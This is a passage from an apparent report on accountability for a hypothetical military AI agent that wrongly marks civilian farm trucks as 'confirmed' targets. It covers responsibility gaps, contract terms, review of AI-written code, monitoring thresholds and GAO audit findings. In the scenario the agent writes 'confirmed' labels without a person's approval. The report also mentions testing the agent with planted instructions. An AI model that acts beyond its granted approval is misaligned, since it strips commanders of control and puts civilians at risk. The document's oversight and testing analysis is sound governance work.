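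No developer can promise a model that never confuses two groups of vehicles, and the office knew that when it bought this one. If the developer withheld test results that showed the weakness, it should answer for the mistake. Otherwise, the office has to explain why its testers never ran a scene in which a group of vehicles splits up.

The commander is responsible for letting the agent write "confirmed" without a person's approval, even if the office's advice was poor. The intelligence officer who typed the instruction is the least responsible, unless the trace shows that they opened the vehicle report and ignored the words "type unknown".

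On these facts the programme office bears the largest share of responsibility. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent, because a better decision by any one of several parties might have prevented the mistake. The duty to repair also doesn't depend on blame, so the integrator has to remove the ten-record limit even if it did nothing wrong.

### Whether long chains leave a gap

This allocation was possible because someone was responsible for each fault and could have done better. Some philosophers doubt that there is always someone responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but that this is unfair for learning machines because manufacturers lack enough control over them. On his argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that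 nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to lethal autonomous weapons.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a chain of actions crosses systems with different owners. The database team may not know that its ranking determines what an agent reads, and the integrator may not know which records matter. Both could meet their own obligations and four farm trucks could still end up in a target file. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads further among owners, users and designers.

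*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four separate gaps:

- nobody whom others can legitimately blame for the harm;
- nobody who can explain the decision to others;
- no explanation to citizens from public institutions;
- nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm in the first place.

A good trace helps with the second and third but does not by itself address the last, which matters most to people living near the crossing.

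Militaries hold a commander responsible for whatever the unit does, with whatever equipment. Australian defence policy applies this idea to AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and does not allow accountability to pass to a technology. Officers must document every delegation and every transfer of accountability. The paper proposes software that keeps the officer's name at the root of each chain of delegated permissions, so the name stays attached when one agent starts others.

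Transfers of responsibility are easy to overlook at a busy headquarters. If the duty officer changes at 10:30, the handover comes after the agent has written "confirmed" but before it has sent the file, while about 20 other chains are also running. The incoming officer should see a list of all the running chains and formally accept each one or stop it.

Command responsibility as a legal doctrine is narrower than the military custom. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the statute, but customary law contains a similar rule. An agent cannot commit a crime, and an honest mistake about farm trucks would not normally be a crime either.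 The doctrine would therefore not cover most agent failures, and responsibility for them would rest on the commander's broader duties under military law and custom.

Those duties determine who must answer for harm, but they don't ensure that this person could have prevented it. It is hard to fairly blame a commander who never learned of the ten-record limit. The reply works only if the commander receives the test results, including the known weaknesses, and has real power to restrict or refuse the agent. If both conditions are met, most of the gap inside the headquarters closes.

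*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions, though a headquarters may be able to avoid them. The paper also describes more constructive proposals, such as Tigard's forward-looking responsibility for correcting what went wrong. This is close to what the programme office needs, because it makes someone responsible for the correction even when nobody deserves blame.

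### What the contract has to secure

A commander cannot give orders to a software company, so the supplier's duties have to be in the contract. Goussac and Boulanin describe contracting as the stage that determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular risks and failures. For the river-crossing agent, the main terms might be:

| Term | Possible wording | Loophole to close |
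|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The supplier shall hand over all its logs for a named task within 24 hours of a request. | A trade-secret exception that the supplier can apply by itself |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier shall give 21 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its routing, and shall not make the change until the office accepts it. | A duty limited to "material" changes, if the supplier decides what is material |
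| Rights to test | The office may test any version at any time, including with planted instructions, and share the results within government. | Terms of use that forbid attacks on the model |
| Incident reporting | The supplier shall report within 24 hours any fault, found with any customer, that could cause wrong labels or unordered actions. | A duty limited to security breaches |

Three weeks' notice leaves time for the simulated runs and the week of human checking estimated earlier. An urgent security fix may have to go in sooner, with a shorter test and the old version on standby. The terms also have to bind the model developer, because the office's contract may be only with the integrator.

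A right to test is of little use without the people and equipment to do it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armed forces need to be able to check suppliers' claims independently. In November 2025, Britain began piloting the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

Standard wording would save each office from drafting these terms alone. The Pentagon's 2022 implementation pathway called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system cannot be used in line with the principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from such purchases,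 for example on data rights or testing terms. GAO recommended that the Department of Defense require this, and the department agreed. The UK Ministry of Defence says British defence organisations have reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms".

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has proposed an AI contract clause whose revisions show where suppliers push back. The March 2026 draft required incident reporting and notice of changes, according to LexBlog. It also barred contractors from using government data to train models for other customers (Holland & Knight, 2026). By June, the agency had added a trade secret exception to the documentation duties and a right for suppliers to fix a breach before the government ends the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*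 (2026). An office that borrows the June text should make sure the exception cannot block an investigation. Investigators often don't need the model's training details, but they do need to know which version was running at the time of the incident.

### When AI writes or changes the software

The checks around the agent are ordinary software, and a programmer may well use AI to write them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, sets rules for this use of AI. The instruction covers nearly all the department's software, including national security systems. Software in research and prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

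Developers remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI generates or modifies. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. All other AI-written code, including scripts and automated tests, needs review and security testing that is the same as, or similar to, that for human-written code. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* explains that code from an agent has a different provenance from human-written code, which complicates the usual inventory of software components.

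Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding tool to remove the ten-record limit after the farm truck case. The change may be a single line that looks like routine maintenance, but it determines whether the agent sees evidence about civilians. The programme office should list the agent's safety-critical functions in advance, including the permission checks, the two-source check, the search limits and the stop procedure. If the same AI tool also writes the test for the change, the test could contain the same error as the code, so a person should write at least some of the test cases.

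The instruction is less clear about agents that write code while they work. An agent might write a short script to sort search results, run it once and discard it. The review rule covers all AI-generated code, but the detailed checks must happen before code joins "a codebase", and this script never joins one. The river-crossing agent cannot run scripts, and the simplest solution is to keep it that way.

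The instruction's accountability rule applies to developers and their code, so it does not divide responsibility for an agent's actions in operation. Its reporting rule is also narrower than a headquarters needs. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities, but a model that mistakes farm trucks for army trucks may not have a vulnerability in that sense. The instruction says contracts for online software services "should" include incident reporting, but it leaves the office to define an incident.

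### A routine for the agent in service

The same instruction requires measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. Components, such as the Army, must verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. Britain's rules, set out in JSP 936, are similar. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary of them by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists continuous monitoring and reliable performance within the conditions the system was designed for.

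A benchmark needs a threshold at which someone must act. Suppose the headquarters accepts that 1 percent of "confirmed" labels will be wrong. If one chain in three produces a "confirmed" label, there are about 240 a day. An officer from outside the intelligence cell checks 30 of them at random each day, which takes 90 minutes at three minutes each. Over a week that is 210 labels, of which about two would be wrong at the accepted error rate.

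| Wrong labels in a week that trigger a review | Chance of a needless review in a given week, if the true rate is still 1% | Chance of a review in a given week, if the rate has risen to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 35% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 60% |

The higher threshold would cause about one needless review a year and have an 84 percent chance of catching the worse agent within two weeks. The lower one would cause a needless review every three weeks, and staff would soon stop taking reviews seriously.

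An officer who sees the same evidence as the agent can find labels that the evidence does not support, but not false labels that it does support. The headquarters should therefore also compare old labels with later patrol reports. It should track how often approvers refuse labels too. If the refusal rate falls from 5 percent in the first month to 0.5 percent in the sixth, the agent may have improved or the approvers may have stopped checking. The planted mistakes described earlier can help the headquarters tell which.

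A target label on a protected site, a drone movement missing from the trace, or a stop that takes longer than the required two minutes is too serious to leave until a weekly count. The affected tool should be suspended the same day.

Approval to use the agent should expire, perhaps after six months, so that continued use requires a decision. It should lapse earlier if the model, tools, mission or connections change beyond agreed limits. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, but it probably doesn't cover the river-crossing agent, so the office has to write its own. The commander renews the approval using the test lead's retest evidence. During retesting, the commander could let the agent write "probable" but not "confirmed".

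Near misses should count as incidents. The farm truck file deserves a review even if the targeting staff rejected it, because the next staff might accept a similar one. After each review, the headquarters should add a test scene based on the incident, give every correction an owner and a deadline, and warn other units that use the same software.

Fear of punishment can keep people from reporting mistakes. Cranefield and Oren cite research that people who expect to answer for their actions can become more cautious about change and less willing to take risks. US military aviation separates safety investigations from those that can lead to discipline, and the headquarters could do the same. The UK Ministry of Defence favours placing working-level Responsible AI officers in units. They would report AI incidents and pass on new guidance, much as safety officers do for accidents.

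The office should also decide in advance what would end the agent's service. Reasons could include two threshold reviews within three months, the supplier's refusal to hand over logs, or the loss of the model version that passed the tests. When service ends, the headquarters cancels the agent's credentials, assigns its open tasks to people and recovers its data. The September instruction recommends that contracts for online services cover help with leaving the service, including the return and destruction of data. The office should make sure the supplier does not destroy records an inquiry might need. Staff also have to practise working without the agent, perhaps for one shift a month, because otherwise the commander may keep a bad agent that nobody can replace.

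### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's review of 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837) examined how far the Pentagon has put its own approach to responsible AI into practice. GAO did the audit in response to a Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defence bill, and it took just over two years. As part of the audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services under the Pentagon, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, and these uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

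EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) report the main results:

| Answer | Components, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
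| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The components had made more progress on committees than on requirements. The three "don't know" answers are also worrying, although the respondents may have been the wrong people to ask. If an office cannot say whether anyone will monitor a system, it has probably not made anyone responsible for monitoring it.

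GAO warns that the results do not apply to the department as a whole. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample, four cases out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The survey is also weak evidence about today's agents because it ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. CDAO thought its count of 378 uses was probably too low, so nobody has a complete list from which to draw a better sample.

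The central support for these offices had also weakened. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that period. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from other components while it built its own oversight structure. The council is meeting again, but no charter sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.

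CDAO's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten include an AI ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office reorganises. CDAO itself has moved down the hierarchy. It reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

Two of the components' answers are directly relevant to the river-crossing agent. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where an agent that reads intelligence databases would have to work. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This lack of transparency is partly a problem of contract terms.

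GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May. The department agreed by email with both new recommendations, but as of late October GAO listed them as open, with no completion date.

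### Why finished tasks do not measure safety

By April 2026, 35 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 pathway (55 percent) were complete. That percentage does not measure how safe the department's AI is or show that it has become safer since 2022.

Counting completed tasks gives each the same weight, though they differ greatly in importance. One of the first tasks that components completed was to appoint or hire leads for responsible AI. That was a sensible start, but an appointment does not by itself change an agent's error rate. A task can also remain marked complete after it has stopped being effective. For example, an office could write a monitoring guide in 2023, mark the task complete, and never update the guide to cover agents.

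Better measures would describe the systems in use, such as how many sampled labels are wrong, how long a stop takes, or how often investigators can trace a label to its sources in 30 minutes. Even these can mislead if people's ability to notice problems changes. Suppose a headquarters has 20 incidents in a year and notices a quarter of them, so it reports five. The next year it has ten and notices 80 percent, so it reports eight. The agent has become safer, but reports have risen by 60 percent. Planted mistakes also help here, because the share that people catch gives a rough estimate of how many real ones they miss.

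Britain publishes less that outsiders can check. Under JSP 936, each defence organisation has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and 17 now have one, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. These officers submit annual statements of assurance with auditable evidence. They answer for their organisation's processes and escalation routes but do not test or certify individual systems, so a British river-crossing agent would still need its own named owners.

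The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 summary of the statements describes implementation as at "a formative stage" and identifies the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge in all of them. The summary is a self-assessment and gives no figures comparable to GAO's on requirements or monitoring. Britain has a clearer line of named officers than the United States, but the American system has had a more thorough public audit.
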